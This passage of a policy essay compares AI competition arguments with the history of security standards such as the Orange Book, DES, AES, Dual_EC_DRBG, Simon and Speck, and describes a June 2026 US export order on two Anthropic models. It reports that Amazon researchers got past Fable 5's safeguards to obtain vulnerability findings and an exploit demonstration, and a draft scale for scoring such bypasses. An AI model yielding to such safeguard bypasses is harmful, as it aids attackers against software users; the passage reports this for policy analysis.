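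### The charge of selective use

The critics' strongest reply is that companies invoke competition with China only when a rule would burden them. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would be effectively over if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to training data while American ones could not use copyrighted works. The same reasoning would apply to almost any law that costs an AI company money, including a tax. The government has been selective too. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the United States. Supporters say such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but the sales are hard to reconcile with the claim that the American lead is too fragile to withstand a safety law.

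Amodei similarly defended a state law in a statement for Anthropic, writing that the real risk to American leadership was the sale of American chips to Chinese data centres, not "a single state law that only applies to the largest companies". Anthropic doesn't sell chips, so it has little to lose from this position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Slowing the race could benefit whichever company is ahead at the time. Karpf also asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

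A self-interested argument can still be correct. A company may dislike a rule's paperwork and still be right that the rule would let a more reckless developer pull ahead. Selective use of the argument is a reason to check its premises more carefully. One way to test a speaker's sincerity is to ask whether they would accept the rule if rivals had to follow it too. Someone who would still refuse has some other objection, such as cost or distrust of regulators, and should defend that objection instead.

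Companies can pass this test too easily, because agreeing to a worldwide rule requires nothing of them while no such rule is in sight. What they accept in the meantime, such as Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators and OpenAI's request to Congress, is better evidence. For each rule they oppose, the companies could also say how many months it would delay them and how that delay compares with their lead. A developer might make a serious case on those grounds against a limit on the pace of research, but would struggle to make one against a duty to report incidents.

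## How earlier security-led technical standards fared abroad

Developers who want binding rules at home mostly hope that other countries will follow. Governments have previously promoted technical standards on security grounds for encryption, wireless networks, internet names and computers that hold secrets. Some spread worldwide, and others failed in a vote. The closest precedent to a government test for AI models is a 1983 American scheme for rating computer security.

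### The Orange Book

By the late 1960s many people could use one computer at the same time, which was awkward for armed forces that had run classified jobs on machines in locked rooms. The US Air Force wanted people without security clearances to share machines that held secrets, but its experts advised that no existing system was safe enough. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces how research on that problem led to the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, which the Defense Department published in August 1983. A center inside the NSA rated commercial products against these criteria.

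The ratings ran from D, for minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. In a C2 system, users decided who could read their files, and the system logged what they did. From B1 upwards, the system itself enforced military secrecy by labelling every file and stopping a program from copying Top Secret text into a file that someone with only a Secret clearance could open. For A1, the developer also had to verify the design mathematically.

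The criteria were public, but vendors found they could not predict the ratings. An early draft of the criteria named IBM's access-control product RACF as an example of C2, yet the evaluators gave it C1 in 1984. In an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries, vendors and evaluators argued for years over what counted as a "named object". One entry defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The center later set up a formal interpretation process, which vendors found opaque and one-sided.

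Demand was also weaker than the center expected. Lipner's figures add up to 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, only 15 of them in the top three classes. Businesses did not want military labels on their files, and a Navy experiment with secure email found a system of this kind almost unusable. The government was too small a customer to change what vendors built. The scheme did get most major vendors to submit their operating systems for C2 ratings, though Lipner doubts this was worth the cost.

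Foreign companies could not get an Orange Book rating, even for products that met its criteria. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reported in *Computers at Risk* (1991) that the NSA's center read its charter as excluding products from foreign vendors. The council concluded that this refusal had "stimulated the development of foreign criteria".

### Europe's separate criteria

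France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom merged their national criteria into the *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (ITSEC) and circulated a draft in 1990. *Harmonised Criteria for the Security Evaluation of IT Systems and Products* (Casey, Brouwer et al., 1990) presented it as serving commercial as well as government users. ITSEC covered data integrity and system availability as well as secrecy. Banks usually worry more about someone altering a payment than reading it, and the Orange Book offered little guidance on preventing alteration.

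Under ITSEC, the Europeans also gave products separate marks for what their security functions did (F1 to F10) and for how confident the evaluators were that those functions worked (E0 to E6). The Americans had combined the two in one grade, and their B2 corresponded roughly to F4 with E4. Under ITSEC, a payment system could combine F6, the mark for data integrity, with whatever level of confidence its buyers needed.

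The Europeans revised the American approach more than they rejected it, since they made sure their ratings could be converted into Orange Book classes. They were also concerned about trade. A British government brochure, *Security Evaluation For IT Products*, lists avoiding "artificial trade barriers" between the four countries as one reason for common criteria. Version 1.2 of the *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* was published for a provisional two years, with the approval of a European Community advisory group.

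The exclusion of their competitors then hurt American vendors, which made much of their money abroad and, as Lipner writes, had to go through one evaluation with the NSA's center and another in Europe. The obvious remedy was for each side to recognise the other's results, but the National Research Council expected difficulties. Ratings depended on judgement, so two laboratories could disagree about the same product, and companies did not want to show their designs to foreign evaluators. NSA staff told the council that recognition might be feasible up to about the B1 level but not higher, where a mistake could expose American secrets.

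### The Common Criteria and the recognition arrangement

In June 1993 the American, Canadian and European agencies behind the rival criteria began writing a single set. According to an annex to the Common Criteria (1999), ISO had started work on an international standard in 1990 but moved slowly. The agencies sent their drafts to the ISO working group, which adopted them as its own drafts from 1994. They finished version 1.0 in January 1996, tried it on real products, opened it to public review and revised it heavily. The revised version became the international standard ISO/IEC 15408 in 1999.

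Security agencies kept firm control of the text throughout. Seven organisations from six countries, including the NSA, its British and Canadian counterparts and NIST, did nearly all the work. ISO added comments, ballots and a wider membership to a document these organisations had mostly written. The United States had given up sole authorship, but it shared the work mainly with five other countries.

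The shared standard did not require countries to accept each other's certificates, so the agencies negotiated a separate mutual recognition arrangement. Officials from Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States signed it on 5 October 1998, while the Netherlands temporarily abstained, according to IEEE's *Common Criteria News*. Australia and New Zealand joined a year later, as the NSA's *Australia and New Zealand Join International Computer Security Product Arrangement* (1999) records. Six more countries, including the Netherlands, brought the total to 13 in May 2000, according to the NSA's *Membership in International Computer Security Arrangement Increases to Thirteen Nations* (2000). Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025) reports that Cyprus became the 36th participant in August 2025.

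About half of these countries only accept certificates that others issue. In 2023, 18 national schemes in the arrangement could issue them. A country could therefore join without first paying for a scheme of its own and build one later, as Poland and Qatar did. Under the May 2000 text on the Common Criteria website, a government may also refuse to accept a certificate when it is choosing a product to protect classified information.

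China adopted the text of ISO/IEC 15408 as a national standard but stayed outside the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Chinese and American evaluators therefore use much the same vocabulary, but neither country has to accept the other's certificates.

Members later narrowed which certificates they would recognise. The Common Criteria grade the depth of an evaluation from EAL1 to EAL7, and the arrangement of 2000 covered grades up to EAL4. In September 2012 the Common Criteria Management Committee agreed to rely more on "collaborative protection profiles", which are detailed lists of requirements and tests for one kind of product, such as a firewall, written jointly by government agencies, vendors and laboratories. For products without such a profile, recognition would stop at EAL2. The committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) records that two nations objected to the EAL2 limit.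 It still took effect in the new arrangement of 8 September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a summary from Germany's information-security agency, BSI.

A later version of the Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement* says the committee wanted to raise the security of ordinary products without severely affecting price or delivery, and to get comparable and reproducible results. The National Research Council had worried about reproducibility in 1991. After two decades, governments had solved the problem mainly by narrowing what they recognised, although several European states continued to accept one another's higher grades under a separate agreement.

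The evaluations were widely accepted, but Lipner writes that researchers who looked for flaws in commercial software from the late 1990s found that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. In 2014 the American scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems, the original purpose of the Orange Book, were not worth their cost. Britain, one of the founders, stopped issuing certificates in 2019, though it still accepts those of other members. Its cybersecurity agency said in a notice on the Common Criteria website that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant and that few British developers or customers wanted it.

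### DES and the doubts about the NSA

Encryption standards are harder to trust, because a government that spies on foreign messages has a motive to weaken the ciphers it recommends. In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, publicly asked for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. IBM submitted one, the NSA examined it, and in January 1977 the bureau published the result as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

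Two changes to IBM's design caused suspicion. The key shrank from 128 bits in IBM's earlier cipher to 56 in DES, and each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. IBM had also altered the S-boxes, the tables that scramble the data, and neither IBM nor the NSA would explain how they had chosen the new ones. A Senate committee reported in 1978 that the NSA had convinced IBM that the shorter key was adequate and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes, but it found no tampering.

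The suspicion about the key's length was right. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated in 1977 that a machine costing about $20 million could find a DES key in roughly a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built one for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency had wanted a key of only 48 bits and settled for 56.

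The suspicion about the S-boxes was wrong. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new attack, differential cryptanalysis, and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith of IBM explained in 1994 that the designers had known of the attack in 1974 and had kept quiet at the NSA's request. Foreign users had therefore spent years distrusting a change that protected them.

Banks around the world used the Data Encryption Standard (DES) despite concerns about it, because they needed a common cipher and DES was available, published and built into American products. Official acceptance was less consistent. ISO came close to adopting DES as an international standard in the mid-1980s, then decided not to standardise ciphers at all, although its banking standards referred to DES. Japanese and Swiss researchers designed alternatives. DES remained a de facto world standard for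 about two decades, though its legitimacy was weak.

### The open competition for AES

NIST ran the search for a successor very differently. In 1997 it invited anyone in the world to submit a cipher and required entrants to explain their design choices. It accepted 15 candidates, from teams in about a dozen countries, and let everyone attack them. Cryptographers presented their results at three public conferences, one of them in Rome. The five finalists included entries from IBM and the American security company RSA. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and published it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001.

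Foreigners could enter the AES competition, criticise and win, but NIST alone chose the winner. It was choosing a standard for American government use, and it took technical advice from the NSA. Almost nobody seems to have minded, because NIST published its reasons and its choice was also the favourite in an informal poll at the last conference. ISO added AES to its list of ciphers in 2005. By then the NSA had approved AES for Top Secret information, which reassured foreign users more than any statement could have, because the agency was relying on a Belgian design to protect American secrets.

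AES supports the claim that a good process can earn acceptance without shared control, though circumstances also helped. DES was visibly failing, banks and software companies needed a replacement, and a cipher is fully specified in mathematics, so a student abroad can examine it as thoroughly as an NSA employee can.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption keys must be unpredictable, so computers generate them with algorithms that turn a small amount of true randomness into a long stream of random-looking numbers. The NSA designed one of these algorithms, Dual_EC_DRBG. ISO standardised it in November 2005, according to Ashur and Luykx's *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*. NIST followed in 2006 and listed it with three other generators.

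The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. A point can be multiplied by a whole number to give another point, and reversing this is infeasible. If the generator's secret state is s, it works as follows, where x( ) means the first coordinate of a point:

- output = x(sQ), with 16 bits removed
- next state = x(sP)

Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. An eavesdropper with that number sees one output and tries the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits to recover the point sQ. Multiplying by d gives

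d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

and the first coordinate of sP is the next state. The eavesdropper can now predict everything the generator will produce, including keys. Nobody else can do this, because finding d from P and Q is infeasible.

In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that a back door was possible, but they could not prove that the NSA had kept d. The standard stayed in place. In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to put weaknesses into encryption standards. NIST advised against using the generator that month, dropped it from a draft in April 2014 and published the revised standard without it in June 2015.

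Dual_EC weakened security in a way the NSA presumably did not intend. The American company Juniper used it in network equipment with its own value of Q. In 2012 intruders replaced that value with another, which would have let them read protected traffic if they knew the matching number. Juniper did not disclose the intrusion until December 2015.

Foreign participation had not prevented any of this, since ISO's members approved the generator. Participation protects a country only if its experts can get the information they need, which here included where P and Q came from. Ordinary precautions could have settled that question. For example, deriving Q from a public text by a fixed rule would have prevented anyone from choosing it to match a secret d.

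### Simon and Speck at ISO

The NSA published two more ciphers, Simon and Speck, in June 2013, the same month the first Snowden stories appeared. They were fast and designed for small devices with little computing power. *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards*, from ESMT, a Berlin business school, attributes the distrust that followed to the timing and the lack of any security analysis or explanation of the design. ISO also needed the ciphers less than the world had needed AES, because it had already standardised two lightweight ciphers, PRESENT and CLEFIA, in 2012.

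The United States proposed adding Simon and Speck to that list in October 2014. Only four countries replied to the first consultation. The United States and Russia supported the proposal, and Germany and Norway objected. Two of the NSA's designers became editors of the project, so they were in charge of answering criticism of their own work. At a meeting in India a year later, one of them said explaining the design was not the designers' job. According to critics who were present, another member of the American delegation called Dual_EC the "elephant in the room" and said the NSA had apologised for it and it was time to move on.

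The designers released an explanation in 2017, and the dispute over it became one of arithmetic. A block cipher scrambles data by repeating a simple step, called a round. Its security margin is the share of rounds beyond the reach of the best known attack. The NSA claimed margins of about 30 per cent on average and more than 25 per cent in every case. ISO experts tried to check this from the document's own figures. For the version of Simon with 128-bit blocks and a 128-bit key, which has 68 rounds, the sum runs like this:

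| Step | Rounds reached, original document | Rounds reached, revised document |
|---|---|---|
| Best single path | 37 | 37 |
| Allowance for many paths combining | 55.5 (plus 50%) | 46.25 (plus 25%) |
| One more round at each end | 57.5 | 48.25 |
| Margin out of 68 rounds | 15% | 29% |

When the experts objected, the designers cut the allowance from 50 to 25 per cent, saying that the first figure had been a "very conservative" upper bound and the second was more accurate. That may well be true, and the lower figure brings the margin close to what they had claimed. But they published no derivation of either number, so the experts had to take the margin on trust. The designers also declined to say whether the NSA knew of attacks that academics had not found.

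The designers did make concessions, withdrawing every version with blocks smaller than 128 bits. Support barely moved:

| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (early 2017) | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Second (2017) | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Third (early 2018) | 14 | 8 | 64% |

Twenty-six countries abstained in the first ballot, and many national bodies lack the expertise to judge a cipher. The second ballot narrowly passed the two-thirds mark, which can be enough to proceed at this stage, but the committee found that serious objections remained and held another ballot. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight national delegations voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue it, and four abstained. The parent committee later ratified the cancellation.

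The working group said its decision was not a judgement on the quality of the ciphers, which had failed to win enough confidence on the information available. Tomer Ashur, the Belgian representative, said more bluntly, "If you can't motivate your decisions, we can't trust you." A paper on the website of East Carolina University quotes both him and Neal Ziring, a technical director at the NSA, who replied that Simon and Speck were "good block ciphers with solid security". Much of what is public about the meetings comes from the NSA's opponents, so their account of how the agency behaved calls for some caution, though the evidence for the votes and the missing explanation does not depend on it.

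Within months, the two ciphers reached ISO through a different subcommittee, which deals with identification technology. The NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* announced that ISO had published standards in November 2018 for using them in radio-frequency identification tags, the chips that track goods in warehouses. ISO/IEC confirmed the Simon standard in April 2024. The ciphers gained partial acceptance because they were proposed for a narrow use that suited their strengths, to a committee less concerned with cryptography.

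### Post-quantum standards

A large quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic, and an eavesdropper can store messages now to decrypt them later. The US government has openly treated this as a matter of security and national advantage. President Biden's 2022 memorandum on the switch to quantum-resistant encryption had "Promoting United States Leadership in Quantum Computing" in its title.

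NIST nevertheless repeated the approach it had used for AES. It called for proposals in 2016, received 82 and spent years letting outsiders attack them. In 2022 Ward Beullens, then at IBM Research in Zurich, broke one finalist, Rainbow, in a weekend on a laptop. Later that year Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru in Leuven broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST published the first three resulting standards on 13 August 2024. European researchers played a large part in designing all three. In March 2025 NIST chose another algorithm, HQC, as a backup for one of them.

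Uptake abroad has been fast. Britain's cybersecurity agency recommends the NIST algorithms and wants organisations to finish moving to post-quantum methods by 2035. Australia's signals agency has approved the same algorithms and set an earlier deadline of 2030. By late October 2025, the network company Cloudflare reported that more than half of the human web traffic it handled used post-quantum key exchange. Most of those users had not chosen it themselves, because browser makers had switched it on.

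Some allies accepted NIST's post-quantum cryptography standards with additions. The German and French agencies advise using a new algorithm together with an older one, so that an attacker has to break both. Germany also recommends two schemes that NIST did not include in its first standards. South Korea held its own competition and chose four algorithms in January 2025. Suspicion of the NSA also remains. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, who worked on several candidates, sued NIST for records of its dealings with the NSA and has disputed NIST's estimate of one algorithm's strength.

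China chose to develop its own new generation of algorithms, and in February 2025 its Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards invited proposals from around the world. It would probably have done this whatever NIST did, because it has long required its own ciphers in much of its government and critical infrastructure. NIST's open process persuaded countries that were willing to be persuaded, but China still wanted independence.

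### WAPI, a Chinese case

In 2003 China published its own security standard for wireless networks, WAPI, arguing that the security built into Wi-Fi was weak. Researchers had indeed broken the original Wi-Fi encryption in 2001. The government planned to make WAPI compulsory for wireless equipment sold in China. But WAPI's cipher was secret, and only about two dozen Chinese companies had it. A foreign manufacturer would have had to work with one of these companies, often a competitor, and share technical details of its products with them.

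American officials objected that China's WAPI requirement was a trade barrier, and in April 2004 China agreed to postpone it indefinitely. China then submitted WAPI to ISO, where it competed with an improved Wi-Fi security standard from IEEE, a US-based engineers' association. National bodies rejected WAPI and approved the IEEE standard in March 2006. China accused its opponents of unfair tactics, tried again in 2009 and later gave up. It still got much of what it wanted at home, because from 2009 mobile phones with Wi-Fi generally had to support WAPI as well to be approved for sale.

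China published WAPI's cipher in January 2006, only weeks before the vote on WAPI. Cryptographers everywhere could then study it, and they found no serious weakness. In 2021 ISO added the cipher, now called SM4, to a standard that also includes AES. Two American state ciphers had failed at ISO three years earlier. The comparison with WAPI is imperfect because SM4 was one more option on a list, while WAPI would have competed with technology already in most laptops. But both had a Chinese origin and a security purpose, so those factors cannot explain why ISO accepted one and rejected the other.

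### Stewardship of internet names

The domain name system translates names such as those of websites into the numeric addresses computers use. Its top level is the root zone, a short file that lists the operators of endings such as .com and .fr. The internet grew out of Pentagon-funded research, and the US government kept the final say over changes to that file. From 1998 a non-profit corporation in California, ICANN, managed the system under contract to the Commerce Department. In 2005 the government said it would keep its role in order to preserve the system's "security and stability".

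Other states objected to this in principle but accepted it in practice, because the system worked and leaving it would have split the internet. In the opinion article *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI*, Pyzyk (2026) argues that the United States rarely misused its position. The notable exception was the Bush administration's opposition to a .xxx ending for pornography, which helped Russia and China argue that internet governance was not independent. The intervention only delayed the new ending, which ICANN approved in 2011, but it hurt the US position by showing that US power over the system was real.

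The Snowden disclosures increased the pressure, although they had nothing to do with the root zone. In March 2014 the Commerce Department offered to give up its role, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. The contract expired on 1 October 2016, and oversight passed to ICANN's community of companies, engineers, governments and users. Pyzyk argues that the handover preserved American norms because the institutions had matured by then. That is plausible, but American stewardship also had an advantage that few standards have, because anyone could read the root zone file and the United States therefore could not have removed a country's domain in secret.

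### The cases compared

| Case | Security origin | Openness of process | Foreign participation | Ability to verify | Outcome abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book (1983) | US Defense Department and NSA | Public text, opaque interpretation | None; foreign vendors shut out | Low for ratings | Europe wrote its own criteria |
| Common Criteria (1999) | Security agencies of six countries | Public review and trials | Joint drafting | Moderate | 36 participants; narrower recognition since 2014 |
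| DES (1977) | IBM design, NSA advice | Open call, secret design reasons | Comments only | High for key length, low for S-boxes | Wide use without full trust |
| AES (2001) | US government data | Open competition | Entrants, critics and winners | High | Worldwide adoption |
| Dual_EC_DRBG (2005–06) | NSA design | Unexplained constants | Approval at ISO | Low on the decisive point | Adopted, then withdrawn |
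| Simon and Speck (2018) | NSA design | Published ciphers, thin explanation | Votes at ISO | Partial | Rejected for general use, accepted for radio tags |
| Post-quantum standards (2024) | US national-security policy | Open competition | Entrants, critics and winners | High | Fast uptake; China separate |
| WAPI (2003) | Chinese government | Secret cipher until 2006 | Only through Chinese partners | None at first | Rejected at ISO, used in China |
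| Domain names (to 2016) | Pentagon research, US oversight | Mixed | Advisory | High | Used everywhere, disputed, handed over |

All the standards in the table had security origins to some degree, so those origins did not decide how the standards fared abroad. Secrecy about a decisive detail did not always prevent adoption, as DES and Dual_EC show, but it made acceptance fragile. Standards that foreign users could check for themselves kept their position best, even where the United States alone made the final choice.

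Nine cases can't establish this as a rule. People remember these standards because they caused or ended a dispute, and a fairer sample would include many uncontroversial successes. One such success, the SHA-2 family of hash functions, which produce short fingerprints of data, doesn't fit the pattern well. The NSA designed SHA-2 and never fully explained the design, but it came out in 2001 and is now used almost everywhere, including in Bitcoin and in the certificates that secure websites. Outside researchers had analyzed it for years before 2013, and cryptographers trusted the NSA more when it came out than they did later.

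The cases also influenced one another, so counting them as nine independent trials would exaggerate the evidence. NIST ran an open competition for AES partly because of the complaints about DES, and Simon and Speck met more resistance because of Dual_EC. The cases better support a simpler claim, that an agency's past conduct changes how much explanation other countries require from it. NIST's center for AI standards works with the intelligence agencies and has orders to pursue dominance, so it should expect other countries to require a lot of explanation.

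### Where AI evaluation differs from cryptography

Cryptographers follow a principle that the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883: a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Publishing a good cipher in full therefore doesn't make it less secure. Some of the tasks in tests for dangerous capabilities have to stay secret, so AI evaluators can copy the open competition for methods and scoring, but not for every test item.

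The object under test is also less accessible. Anyone could download Rijndael and attack it for years before a bank relied on it. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model, which its developer may replace within months. A cipher also gives the same output for the same input and key on every computer, while a model's score varies from run to run and with the tools and instructions that testers give it. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task 10 per cent of the time and two laboratories each try it 50 times. The standard error of each result is

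√(0.1 × 0.9 / 50) ≈ 0.042

or about four percentage points. One laboratory could easily report 6 per cent and the other 14 without either making a mistake. If a threshold stood at 10 per cent, they would disagree about whether the model had crossed it.

Countries also have less need to agree on how to test AI models than on encryption. Two computers can't exchange encrypted messages unless they use the same cipher, which pushes everyone towards a common standard. Japan and the United States could test the same model in different ways, and the only obstacle would be the cost to the developer. AI also lacks a shared central point, like the internet's root zone, that would keep other countries from leaving a US-led system. Pyzyk thinks the protocols AI agents use to deal with one another might become such a point, and urges the United States to lead in writing them. But those protocols would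 be standards for connecting systems, and writing them would not make anyone accept an American judgement about which models are dangerous.

AI evaluation resembles the Common Criteria much more than AES because it also relies on experts who examine a complicated commercial product, partly from confidential evidence, and issue a judgement that foreigners have to decide whether to trust. Rivals in one market merged their criteria and dozens of countries joined, which is encouraging for international acceptance of AI evaluations. But progress was slow and recognition was limited. Fifteen years passed between the Orange Book and the first recognition arrangement, and governments still kept classified uses out of it. The equivalent for AI would probably be early agreement on published tests of moderate depth, while each government went on judging the most dangerous capabilities for itself.

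## The June 2026 order cutting off foreign access to two US models

In June 2026 the US government used export law, rather than a published test, to make a judgement about dangerous capabilities. On 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two new models from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. Anthropic shut both down worldwide. They returned within three weeks, but by then politicians and researchers in countries including Canada and South Korea had cited the shutdown as a warning against depending on American AI.

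### The order and the dispute over its grounds

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and refused most requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets vetted organisations use the model to find flaws in software.

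Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners abroad, foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and took effect at once. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too.

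In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to Reuters reporting relayed in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official gave a more specific reason: another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards, and Anthropic would not pause the release. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used Mythos, but relies on one unnamed person for this.

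Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. The other company was Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws and could produce the same demonstration. If so, restricting Fable 5 did not keep that ability from China. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a commercial interest in getting the model back on sale. The comparison also has no bearing on whether a Chinese group had used Mythos.

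Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, including autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Defense Department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first time it had done so to an American company, according to the Atlantic Council. Anthropic is contesting the designation in court.

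Nobody has shown that the export order was a punishment, though some readers will suspect it was. The administration also asked OpenAI, which was not part of that dispute, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. But this was only a request, while Anthropic received a licence requirement with penalties. Foreign governments could not tell how much of the difference came from the models and how much from the dispute.

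### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

People who use Fable 5 send prompts to a server and get answers back, but never receive the model itself. The Commerce Department treated this exchange as an export, which lawyers found novel.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Anthropic's letter. One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported hacking ability provided some factual basis for the concern about foreign intelligence services,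 but it knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the word "release". Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The bureau has usually taken release to mean handing over the technology itself, such as source code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, and in 2016 it said that potential access is not a release. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the bureau lacks that power now.

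The government's best reply is that rivals can use access for distillation, which may gradually transfer the technology to them. The Harvard essay counters that the regulations exclude compiled programs from this kind of export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct their source code. If that doesn't make a compiled program a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make an AI model's answer one. This seems right as a reading of the regulations, but it is less reassuring about the danger, given what US agencies allege about Chinese distillation.

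Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to rule on that claim.

### How access came back

Lutnick first relaxed the order on 26 June. He let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, but kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic said the approved organisations were American and ran or defended critical infrastructure.

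The restrictions ended on 30 June, when Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls on both models that day. DW also dates the announcement to late on 30 June, but the Atlantic Council gives the end date as 1 July, the day public access to Fable 5 resumed. At that point, Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's international members.

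In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company also trained a new filter that it says stops the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests.

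The episode did produce the beginnings of a standard. Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed measure of when a bypass, or "jailbreak", was serious enough to act on, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a bypass on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
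- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

The Amazon finding, as Anthropic describes it, would score low on the first criterion. With a shared scale, Lutnick could still have disagreed, but he would have had to say which score he disputed. Anthropic hopes the work will become a template for global coordination. The three partners it names are American, though it has invited other developers to join.

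### Responses abroad

The European Commission responded on 14 June. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, accepted that the new models "raise serious cybersecurity concerns" and called them a shared challenge, but said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Euronews, 2026). He also said the affair further illustrated why Europe needs more technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. The Commission had launched a package with that aim earlier in June, so the order strengthened an existing policy.

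Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. That account also rests on an unnamed source. If accurate, it is discouraging for allies who hope technical cooperation will earn them better treatment, because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, drew the general lesson that "it is never a good idea to have one option", as quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

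European researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* agreed that the shutdown was a warning but disagreed about how to respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to build and run its own capable models, and Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for an "Airbus moment" of joint investment. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like these. He would secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen shares some of his pessimism because Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity. He also thinks Mistral has fallen far behind.

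Röttger's plan could work sooner, but a contract with Anthropic would not have helped anyone on 12 June, because the company had to obey its own government. The plan's trade threat, however, might have mattered to Washington.

Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and South Korea's state internet-security agency had joined Glasswing ten days before the order. They had login details but had not yet started using Mythos, according to *US export controls on Mythos put South Korea's Project Glasswing membership* (Shin, 2026). The science ministry said it was calmly clarifying the facts. Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential AI adviser, warned that "this kind of thing can keep happening at any time" and wanted domestic capability alongside global cooperation. Japan also had reason to be surprised, because its finance minister had said in May that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told her of plans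 to give Japan early access to Mythos (*Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic*, Nation Thailand, 2026).

India is the second-largest market for Claude. A senior Indian official said the government would raise the loss of access through diplomatic channels (Das and Aryan, 2026, *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*). Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative* objected that the order treated allies and adversaries alike, and compared it with the technology controls that followed India's 1974 nuclear test.

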